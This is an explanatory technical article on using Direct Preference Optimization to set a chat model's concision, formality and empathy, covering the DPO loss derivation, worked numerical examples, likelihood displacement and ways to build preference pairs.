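# Setting a chat model's concision, formality and empathy with Direct Preference Optimization

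## Preference pairs, chat models and the three style properties

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on examples that each contain a prompt and two responses, with the better response marked. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to fit a model to human preferences. DPO can be used to change three properties of a chat model's style: how brief its responses are, how formal they are, and how well they respond to the user's feelings.

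### How a chat model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. In a chat product, the text so far includes the user's message, any earlier turns and usually a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

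The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09. Real responses can be hundreds of tokens long, and their products are tiny, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token response is about −2.4. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response. Adding a token can never raise the sum, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones.

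A model's style is a pattern in these probabilities. For example, a model might open its reply to a complaint with "Thank" 40% of the time and "Hey" 2% of the time, and the opening changes the probabilities of everything after it. Training a style changes these probabilities across many prompts at once. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

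### The order of training

Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, notes that a base model continues a user's text instead of answering it. Given a customer's question, it may well add a second question, as if the text were a list of questions.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference training, which includes DPO, then uses comparisons between responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what earns a high score, for instance from a program that checks a mathematical answer. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, according to *Sycophantic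 Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For companies with a product in use, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference training as a continuing process, with new comparisons and new test prompts.

A developer who only wants a different style normally starts with a model that already follows instructions and gives it one more round of preference training.

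### What a preference pair contains

OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives the example of a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp, that wants an energetic and friendly support assistant. A customer asks when a gadget ordered last week will arrive. One response opens with "Hey there, awesome friend!", thanks the customer, asks for the order number and uses emojis. The full text of the other is "Provide your order number for delivery status." The company marks the friendly response as better, so it becomes the chosen response and the terse one becomes the rejected response. Together with the prompt, they form a preference pair.

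Another company could take the same two responses and swap the marks. In a second example from the guide, an organisation with a professional tone rejects "Yo, just leave some quick stars or whatever, it's chill!" and chooses a polite set of directions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. A model can still learn from the comparison when both are poor.

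In the Good Vibes pair, the friendly response is warmer than the terse one, but it is also longer, more casual and full of emojis. The mark does not show which of these differences the company wanted, a problem that matters for all style training. An unintended difference is any property, other than the wanted style, that separates chosen from rejected responses. If the company wanted only warmth, the extra length would be an unintended difference.

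Pairs also differ in where their responses come from. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy responses come from any other source, such as a different model or a human writer. Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" somewhat loosely, to include samples from closely related models. Either a person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares responses) can mark which response is preferred.

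### Why people can choose a tone they could not write

A support manager may see that one response sounds cold and another sounds right, but be unable to write the ideal response, let alone a thousand of them. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes preferences as what to use when no right answer exists, and gives "Which tone is kinder?" as an example. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) informally explains why judging is easier than writing. Writing means searching a vast space of possible texts for one that meets several demands together, whereas judging starts with a candidate text. Rafailov and colleagues add a practical reason to use preferences, which is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

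People's preferences drift while they label, as Lambert warns, and depend on how the choice is framed. A single judgement also has to cover tone, length, format and accuracy. Without a written standard for "warm", two labellers can easily mark the same pair in opposite ways, which gives the model no consistent training signal.

### What DPO removed from the earlier method

Before 2023, the standard way to train on comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov and colleagues describe three phases:

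1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations.
2. That model writes pairs of responses, people say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores.
3. The chat model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to raise its scores.

The third phase includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point. Without it, the model can drift towards text that the reward model wasn't trained to score accurately, or repeat a few high-scoring responses.

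*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method improved machine-written summaries in 2020, and that in 2022 people preferred the responses of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, to those of much larger base models. But the method was often unstable, and it took a lot of computing because developers had to train several models and keep sampling new text throughout the last phase. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs an additional model to estimate how well a response is going.

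DPO keeps the comparisons but removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the sampling during training. It uses a fixed set of pairs to train the model, called the policy, to raise the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. The policy is compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The change in a response's probability between the two replaces the reward model's score and is therefore called an implicit reward. Beta sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a higher beta means less change. Training minimises the DPO loss, a formula that combines these parts.

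Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, and it was better at controlling the sentiment of generated text, which is the closest of the three tasks to controlling style.

### Concision

A concise response answers the prompt fully in few words. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) write a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt, which is the shortest answer that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient. They count every character beyond it as excess. The excess can include a restatement of the question, a generic caveat, or an opening such as "Great question!"

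A short response is not necessarily concise. A scoring guide in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) classes a short response with little content as empty, and does not class a long response full of useful content as verbose. *ConCISE* (2025) similarly calls for the fewest words possible without losing accuracy.

The baseline method suits only a narrow range of prompts. Borisov and colleagues chose 304 prompts that have an obvious short answer, such as the capital of a country or a one-line command, and revised or removed those on which reviewers kept disagreeing. A question such as how to tell a parent about a diagnosis has no single minimal answer to measure a response against, so a developer has to decide what the response must contain before calling anything padding.

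### Formality

Formality is the register of a text, from casual speech to official prose. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, divide the range into three levels:

- Informal text has slang, emojis, interjections and non-standard spelling ("LOL that was sooo weird").
- Casual text is grammatically clean but uses contractions and addresses the reader directly ("Hey, I'm not sure what happened, but it was quite weird").
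- Formal text hedges, turns verbs into nouns and prefers passive constructions ("It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear").

The middle level matters because tidy writing is easy to mistake for formal writing. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck 1,000 sentences labeled formal in a standard dataset, only 98 met their definition. The writers had been asked to make informal text more formal, and many did little more than remove the slang. Preference pairs carry the same risk, since a chosen response that is only less sloppy than the rejected one does not show the model what formal prose looks like.

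Chat models start on the formal side of this range. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the text that models write in different settings and found that, given a neutral prompt, models write in a fairly formal register, close to that of news and school writing. Prompts that suggested a video blog or a Reddit post produced five to ten times as many contractions.

### Empathy

In a response, empathy means recognising the user's feelings and responding to them appropriately. It is a property of the text, so a response can be empathetic whether or not the model feels anything. People, too, can feel empathy without expressing it well. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people offer support to a simulated partner in trouble, and found that those who described themselves as empathetic were no better at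 expressing empathy.

Their study scored six behaviours. Encouraging the other person to say more, validating the emotion and showing understanding of what happened tend to make people feel heard. Giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the emotion tend to make them feel unheard. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) has an older, similar scheme with three categories: emotional reactions, interpretations of the person's experience, and explorations of what the person has left unsaid. It classes "Everything will be fine" as a weak emotional reaction because the phrase alludes to a feeling without naming it.

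*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that no framework for judging empathy is generally accepted, and that context can override any of them. Kumar and colleagues observe that a phrase can validate in one conversation and patronise in another. The effect of advice also depends on context, which matters in customer service because the customer has usually written to get a solution.

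Empathy must also be distinguished from sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy. A reply can acknowledge a feeling, as in "I can see why that upset you", without endorsing the user's claim. "You're right, the courier is to blame" does endorse a claim, and it is sycophantic if the courier is not to blame.

### How the three properties interact

Suppose a customer writes that a birthday present has not arrived and the party is on Thursday. The responses below differ mainly in style, except the last, which leaves out what the customer needs.

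| Version | Response | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Your parcel is delayed and will arrive on Friday. You can cancel it for a full refund. | 17 |
| With acknowledgement | I'm sorry, that's hard news so close to the party. Your parcel is delayed and will arrive on Friday. You can cancel it for a full refund. | 27 |
| Casual | Hey, your parcel's running late, but it'll be with you on Friday. You can cancel for a full refund. | 19 |
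| Formal | It appears that delivery of the parcel has been delayed until Friday. Cancellation is available, upon request, with a full refund. | 21 |
| Clipped | It's late. | 2 |

The acknowledgement adds ten words but no information about the parcel. A measure of length would count those words as excess, yet a disappointed customer may need them, so a developer who wants both concision and empathy has to decide which acknowledgements are necessary. Formality also adds length. In the dataset that Yu and colleagues built, formal sentences average 80 characters and their casual counterparts 53.

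The casual version says nothing about the customer's feelings, but many readers would find it warmer than the plain one. *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023) describes an earlier study in which young participants called an informal chatbot "friendly," "kind," and "warm" and a formal one "boring" and "rigorous". *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) cites customer service research in which emoticons made employees seem warmer but less competent. A rater looking for empathy may therefore reward contractions and a cheerful greeting, and a model trained on those ratings may learn to use them.

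*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) compared a warm, friendly chatbot with a brief, direct one in a task that involved guiding people across a map. Users of the friendly version were more satisfied, and more of them reached the right place. People who got plain written directions and no chatbot did best. The friendly version also repeated instructions to confused users and added remarks about landmarks, so its advantage may not come from tone alone.

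### Other ways to set a style, and when to use DPO

A system prompt takes the least effort. It changes no weights, and a developer can rewrite it in a minute. Derner and colleagues used system prompts to produce both of their chatbot's styles. SFT suits a developer who has good examples of the desired style, but it gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while the model generates text, so the developer needs access to those activations. Reinforcement learning scores new responses during training and needs more computation, as well as a reward that captures the style.

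OpenAI recommends DPO where quality is subjective. Its documentation lists chat messages with the right tone and style among the method's best uses, but its 2025 guide also lists tone among the things SFT is good for, so the two methods' uses overlap. OpenAI recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses before DPO, and advises against DPO for entirely new tasks and where people have no clear preference.

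In the guide's demonstration, OpenAI generated 500 preference pairs for Good Vibes Corp, trained on 400 of them, and had an LLM judge score the responses from 0 to 4. The average rose modestly, by 0.45 from 2.525. OpenAI told the judge to reward emojis and exclamation marks, so the gain mostly shows that the responses became livelier. The chosen responses came from a model whose system prompt asked for extreme friendliness, which means prompting alone could already produce the style.

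DPO is useful when a model does not reliably follow style instructions, or when a developer can pick the better of two responses but cannot supply ideal ones. It requires a model the developer can train. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had not used it before in May 2026, and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. A newcomer now has to use another provider or a model with downloadable weights.

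## How the DPO loss turns a difference in style into a change in the model

A preference pair marks one of two responses as preferred but doesn't score either one for formality or warmth. The DPO loss turns that preference into a change in the model's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the RLHF objective, and their derivation explains what beta means and why both responses must answer the same prompt.

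In the formulas below, π(y) is the policy's probability for a response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same response. Both depend on the prompt, which the formulas omit. Logarithms are natural, so changes in log-probability are in nats. A response whose log-probability rises by 1 nat becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that every response has a score r. A rater prefers response A to response B with this probability:

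P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and here that number is the difference between two scores. Differences of 0, 1 and 3 give probabilities of 50%, 73% and 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change their difference, so the probability stays the same.

In RLHF, developers train the reward model to estimate r by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. The loss for a pair is close to zero when the chosen response scores far higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response's score rises above the chosen one's.

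A single score per response is a strong assumption for style, since one rater may value brevity and another warmth.

### The reward objective and its solution

In its last phase, RLHF trains the chat model to maximise this objective:

average of r(y) over the policy's own responses − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses. Beta (β) is the price of each nat of change.

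The best policy has an exact formula:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective for a given prompt gives β log Z − β × KL(π, π_best). Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π_best.

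Suppose a reference model is equally likely to write a formal and a casual response, and the formal one has a reward 1 point higher. The best policy then adds 1/β nats to the log-odds of the formal response. With a β of 1, this multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which gives the formal response a probability of 73%. With a β of 0.1, it multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000.

Computing Z would mean scoring every possible text, so nobody can use the formula directly. RLHF approaches the best policy through reinforcement learning instead.

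### Removing the reward model

The formula can also run backwards, from the policy to the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_best(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Z depends only on the prompt, so the term β log Z is the same for both responses and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. It would not disappear if the two responses answered different prompts. Replacing π_best with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for one pair:

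loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The two terms inside σ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and their difference is the reward margin. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs and needs only probabilities that the two models can compute.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and so affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. But DPO's equivalence with RLHF assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the two methods can lead to very different policies when real preferences do not fit this model.

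### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Each training step moves the model's weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, that direction is:

β × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The symbol ∇ is the change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor scales this change by a number between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the policy has the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when the margin is already large, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

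Take the customer whose birthday present is late, and suppose the company prefers the formal reply to the casual one. With a beta of 0.1, the numbers are:

| Stage | Chosen (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| After some training | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| If training had gone the wrong way | −2 | +3 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

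The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of 0. In the second row, the formal reply has become 7.4 times as likely and the casual one one-twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, which gives a margin of 0.5.

Although the ratio between the two probabilities has changed by a factor of almost 150, the gradient weight has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. With a beta of 1, the same change would give a margin of 5 and a weight of 0.007, and the pair would have almost no further effect. A higher beta therefore limits change during training by making the weight fall after a smaller movement in the policy. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, also describe how a higher beta restrains further updates once the margin is positive.

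Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, so a higher beta would by itself make early steps larger. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients, which removes most of that difference.

### The policy that minimises the loss

Pan and colleagues worked out which policy would minimise the loss if training could continue until no improvement remained. They assume that, for a given prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution, w, and the rejected response comes independently from another, l. The loss-minimising policy is then:

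π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × [w(y) / l(y)]^(1/β)

The result does not require the Bradley-Terry model. The paper's proof uses a functional derivative, but a shorter argument gives the same formula. Among pairs made up of responses A and B, A is chosen in a share proportional to w(A) × l(B), and B in a share proportional to w(B) × l(A). The loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals the fraction of these pairs in which A is chosen. The margin between A and B must then be log[w(A) / l(A)] − log[w(B) / l(B)], so each response's implicit reward is log[w(y) / l(y)] plus a constant. Dividing by beta and exponentiating gives the formula.

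If the rejected responses come from the reference model and beta is 1, π_ref cancels out and the policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. With a beta below 1, the policy overshoots that distribution.

In style training, a property that is equally common among chosen and rejected responses cancels out of the ratio w/l. If 40% of the responses on each side open with an apology, the pairs don't train the model to apologise more or less often. Any property that is more common on one side changes, and the exponent 1/β amplifies the change.

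Suppose that 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected responses are formal, that they differ in no other way, and that the reference model is formal half the time. The ratio w/l is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for formal responses and 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 for informal ones. When beta is 1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of a formal response by 3 ÷ 1/7 = 21, from 1:1 to 21:1, which makes about 95% of responses formal. When beta is 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 21^10, or about 17 trillion, which makes almost 100% of responses formal.

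The factor of 21 also follows from counting the pairs:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Informal | 63% |
| Informal | Formal | 3% |
| Formal | Formal | 27% |
| Informal | Informal | 7% |

The formal response is the chosen one in 63% of pairs and the rejected one in 3%, a ratio of 21 to 1. In the other 34%, both responses have the same style, so these pairs contribute nothing to formality.

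The formula applies equally to intended and unintended differences. If bullet points appear in 20% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of using them by 2.25 at a beta of 1 and by about 3,300 at a beta of 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, a model that used bullet points in 10% of its responses before training would use them in more than 99% afterward.

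Real data often breaks the assumption of independent draws. For example, a judge who consistently applies a rule favouring formality will always pick the more formal of two sampled responses. The shares of 90% and 30% could then come from a dataset in which the formal response wins in 60% of pairs and never loses, and the two responses are equally formal in the other 40%. In that case the factor is infinite instead of 21, and the optimum is 100% formal at any beta. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one of two responses always wins, the optimal policy gives the other zero probability, however strong the KL penalty.

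### Why real runs stop short of the optimum

In the example with independent draws, the optimal margin between a formal and an informal response is log 21, or about 3, whatever the value of beta. At that margin, the gradient weight is about 0.045 on the many pairs in which the formal response wins and 0.955 on the few in which it loses, so the two groups' effects balance. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 3 requires a relative change of 30 nats, while the pair in the numerical example had moved by only 5. Developers usually train for a few passes over the data with small steps, and the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so most runs end well before this balance.

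With a finite dataset, there may be no balance to reach. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a response actually preferred 80% of the time can easily win every comparison in a small sample. In language data, most pairs occur only once, so the chosen response has an observed win rate of 100%. A sufficiently flexible model can always lower the loss on such pairs by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. They mention early stopping as one way to limit this overfitting, and argue that RLHF overfits less in practice because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly, which keeps the scores moderate.

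The style can change a lot long before training reaches the optimum. Starting from 50% formal, an increase of 1 nat in the log-odds of formality gives 73% formal, 2 nats give 88% and 3 nats give 95%. The change in a whole response's log-probability is a poor measure of the change in these log-odds, because it adds up changes in hundreds of tokens, many of which have nothing to do with formality.

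Stopping early also limits the effect of small unintended differences between the chosen and rejected responses. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so the push on a property is proportional to the gap between its share of the chosen responses and its share of the rejected ones. In the example, that gap is 60 percentage points for formality and 10 for bullet points. If the model can change the two separately, the initial push towards bullet points is a sixth as strong. With longer training, the effect of the smaller gap can catch up.

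A developer therefore cannot read the strength of the final style from beta alone. The learning rate and the number of steps matter too.

### A direction without a target amount

The loss falls whenever the margin grows. A pair whose chosen response is slightly more formal than the rejected one favors more formality but sets no target level.

In theory, a developer could encode an amount in the data. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive which rejected responses would make a given target policy the optimum, assuming that the chosen responses follow the reference model's distribution:

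l(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × [π_ref(y) / π_target(y)]^β

Suppose the reference model is formal 50% of the time, the target is 70% and beta is 0.1. By this formula, 50% of the chosen responses and 47.9% of the rejected ones should be formal. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, chance typically shifts each share by about 1.6 points, so a gap of 2.1 points is too small to rely on. It is more practical to measure the model's formality at several points during training and keep the version closest to the target.

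Pairs can define a level more directly if the rejected responses fall on both sides of it. A company that wants clean, casual English could choose casual responses over slang in some pairs and over official prose in others. The ratio w/l is then highest in the middle of the range, and further training concentrates the policy there instead of pushing it to an extreme.

Another option is to replace DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which instead penalizes the squared distance from a fixed margin. In the notation of the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the IPO loss is (reward margin − 1/2)². The pair in the numerical example has a margin of exactly 0.5, so IPO would stop pushing the two responses apart, while DPO would continue with a weight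 of 0.378. IPO sets a target for how far apart the two responses' probabilities move, but it still does not specify how formal the model's responses should be.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. In the numerical example, the chosen response gained 2 nats and the rejected one lost 3. If the chosen response had instead lost 2 nats and the rejected one 7, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474, even though the chosen response would be only 14% as likely as before.

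In practice, the average log-probability of the chosen responses often goes down along with the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

DPO can fail catastrophically, making the preferred reply less likely and one with the opposite meaning more likely. One experiment used a single prompt to train models to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose. This happens because the model represents each token as a vector, and the training step moves the model along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels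 what the two words have in common, including much of their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word.

In a second experiment, which used full responses, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses sampled from the model itself. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. When only one response refused, it was always labelled as the preferred one. Yet after DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

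Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", in which most of the probability that training takes from one token goes to the token that was already the most likely. Less likely tokens tend to lose probability as well. Suppose that at one point in a rejected response, the model gives 80% to the most likely token, 15% to an alternative and 5% to the token actually in the text. One large step against the last token, with the scores of all three free to move, can change these figures to about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. The alternative loses two thirds of its probability, although no preference label marked it as worse. The effect is stronger when the rejected text was unlikely to begin with, as is common with off-policy responses. In style training, lowering the probability of text that the model would rarely write could therefore strengthen its existing style instead of the wanted one.

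*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause of displacement, the fall in probability of both responses in a pair, in the loss itself. It proves that DPO's loss also corresponds to a weaker objective, in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the responses in the dataset. Under the best policies for that objective, each response in a pair has at most 37% of its original probability, provided that some other response has at least as high a reward. This condition almost always holds, because a prompt has countless other possible responses. The paper's alternative loss increases the effective beta for a response as its probability falls. In tests on summaries with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

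Won and colleagues interpret displacement as the policy spreading probability over more responses, and their experiments suggest that this helps with general instruction-following. The harm is clearer in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct (*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, 2026). Style training is probably closer to general instruction-following, because a formal apology, for example, has many acceptable wordings, and probability that leaves one can easily go to another. A falling chosen log-probability is still a reason to read the model's outputs.

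Razin and colleagues developed a score that measures how similar the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses are. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, and the sets with higher scores had more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict displacement, so a pair may be risky even if its two texts look very different. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, as pairs for concision typically do.

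### Adding a likelihood term

A common remedy adds a second term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response:

total loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(chosen)

The added term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, and λ sets its strength. If the chosen response becomes less likely, the total loss rises even when the margin stays the same. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, so choosing better pairs may help more than changing the loss.

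Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, examined one training run with this term in detail. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, λ was 0.5, and the loss used the average log-probability per token. Of the 647 pairs, 447 contrasted long analytical answers with shorter versions that lacked numbers and dates. The log-probability of the chosen responses hardly changed, while that of the rejected responses fell by about 14 nats per token, so more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected text less likely.

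Although the chosen responses stayed stable, accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on a task that required a single label as the answer. It fell by 3.5 points on writing structured tool calls and barely changed on extracting facts from filings. The label task was the furthest in format from the long answers preferred in the style pairs, which may explain the loss, but Yuan did not test that explanation. Yuan also did not run a comparison without the likelihood term, so it is unclear how much the term helped keep the chosen responses stable.

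The likelihood term has another drawback for style training. In the DPO loss, whatever the two responses share tends to cancel out. The likelihood term does not subtract the rejected response, so it trains the model to imitate everything in the chosen one, including stock phrases and factual errors that appear in both responses. A developer who adds this term therefore needs chosen responses that are good enough to imitate, whereas plain DPO can make use of mediocre ones.

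## Building preference pairs that show the wanted style

DPO strengthens whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so a developer has to decide what that difference should be before generating any text.

### Writing the style rule

A style rule states what the developer wants, for which prompts, and where the style must not apply. Brevity is harmful if it removes a step from a safety warning, and a cheerful greeting is wrong for someone closing a dead parent's account. A suitable style can also come at the wrong moment. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *StageWell*, a project on Chinese support conversations, that a reply can sound warm and still fail, for example by repeating its sympathy when the user is ready to move on.

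An online shop could give its annotators or LLM judge this rule:

> Score each reply from 1 to 5 for how much it sounds like a friendly, competent shop assistant. Look for plain words, contractions and, if the customer is upset, one sentence that acknowledges it. This applies to questions about orders, deliveries and returns. If the customer mentions a death, an injury or fraud, score calm, plain replies highest and cheerful ones lowest. Throw out any reply that contains an error or leaves out a warning, a cost or a deadline, however good its tone.

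Scoring replies one at a time keeps their order consistent. OpenAI asks for this consistency, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Scoring this way may also produce better labels. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of prompting an LLM judge and trained a model on the labels from each. The simplest prompt, which showed the judge one response and gave no guidelines, led to an average benchmark score of 43.5. Comparing two responses led to 41.5, and adding detailed guidelines and explanations to the comparison led to 40.3. That judge was rating general quality, which it could do without instructions. A judge needs a few sentences of guidance to apply a shop's house style, but the result is a reason to keep that guidance short.

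An exception to the style rule affects the model only if the preference pairs include examples of it. For the customer closing a parent's account, the calm reply should be the chosen response and the cheerful one the rejected response. If the cheerful response is chosen in every pair, the model has no examples of when to be calm instead.

### Ways to make the pairs

The table compares five methods. The amounts of work are for 1,000 pairs before any filtering.

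| Method | Work for 1,000 pairs | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite system prompts | 2,000 responses from one model | Both styles are exaggerated |
| Prompted teacher against untouched student | 1,000 responses from each of two models | The model learns to tell the two sources apart |
| Rewriting | 1,000 responses and 1,000 rewrites | The rewriter adds its own habits |
| Sampling and ranking | 4,000 responses and 4,000 scores, at four samples per prompt | The samples are too similar |
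| Delta learning | 1,000 responses from each of two models | The pairs differ in general quality and length, not in the wanted style |

When the two responses are generated with opposite system prompts, the developer already knows which one to prefer and needs no judge. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives an angry and a neutral reply to the same query as an example of a valid pair. Because one model writes both responses, they share its knowledge and favourite phrases. But a model told to be rude writes replies that it would never give a customer, and making those less likely changes little in practice. A milder version uses the model's ordinary reply as the rejected response. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for refusals with a small language model. The developers used a system prompt to make the model refuse, then paired that refusal with its normal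 response. They preferred this to using refusals written by people.

If the model being trained cannot produce the style well even when prompted, a stronger teacher model can supply the chosen responses. Open Character Training, a method for giving models a persona, takes its chosen responses from a prompted teacher and its rejected ones from the unmodified student. The drawback is that every chosen response then has the teacher's vocabulary and layout as well as the wanted style.

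Rewriting gives more control over what changes. Wang and colleagues took flawed replies from a model that had already gone through SFT, identified one fault in each, such as weak acknowledgement of a feeling, and had the reply rewritten to repair it, keeping its purpose and the preceding conversation the same. In the resulting 1,849 pairs, the rejected replies average 46 characters and the chosen ones 44, so the model can learn almost nothing from length. Across four models, the average quality score rose from 2.67 to 3.82 after SFT, and DPO on the pairs raised it to 3.99. Wang and colleagues used the same checklist to find the faults and to score the results, which favours their method. *PsyAgent* (2026) instead keeps a good response as chosen and degrades a copy of it to make the rejected one. This takes little work, but a crudely damaged text may be unlike anything the model would write.

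Sampling and ranking builds preference pairs from the variety in a model's own responses. For LLM-jp-4, a Japanese language model, developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had a judge score them from 1 to 10. They paired the best with the worst and discarded pairs if one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe negative thoughts, uses two other useful filters, a minimum difference in score and the removal of near-duplicates. People can rank the responses instead of a judge, but each pair then costs much more.

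The method fails if the model rarely writes in the wanted style. If 40% of its replies are casual, four samples include both casual and non-casual replies about 84% of the time. If only 2% are casual, this happens only about 8% of the time, and most of the samples are wasted. A system prompt that makes the style more common solves this.

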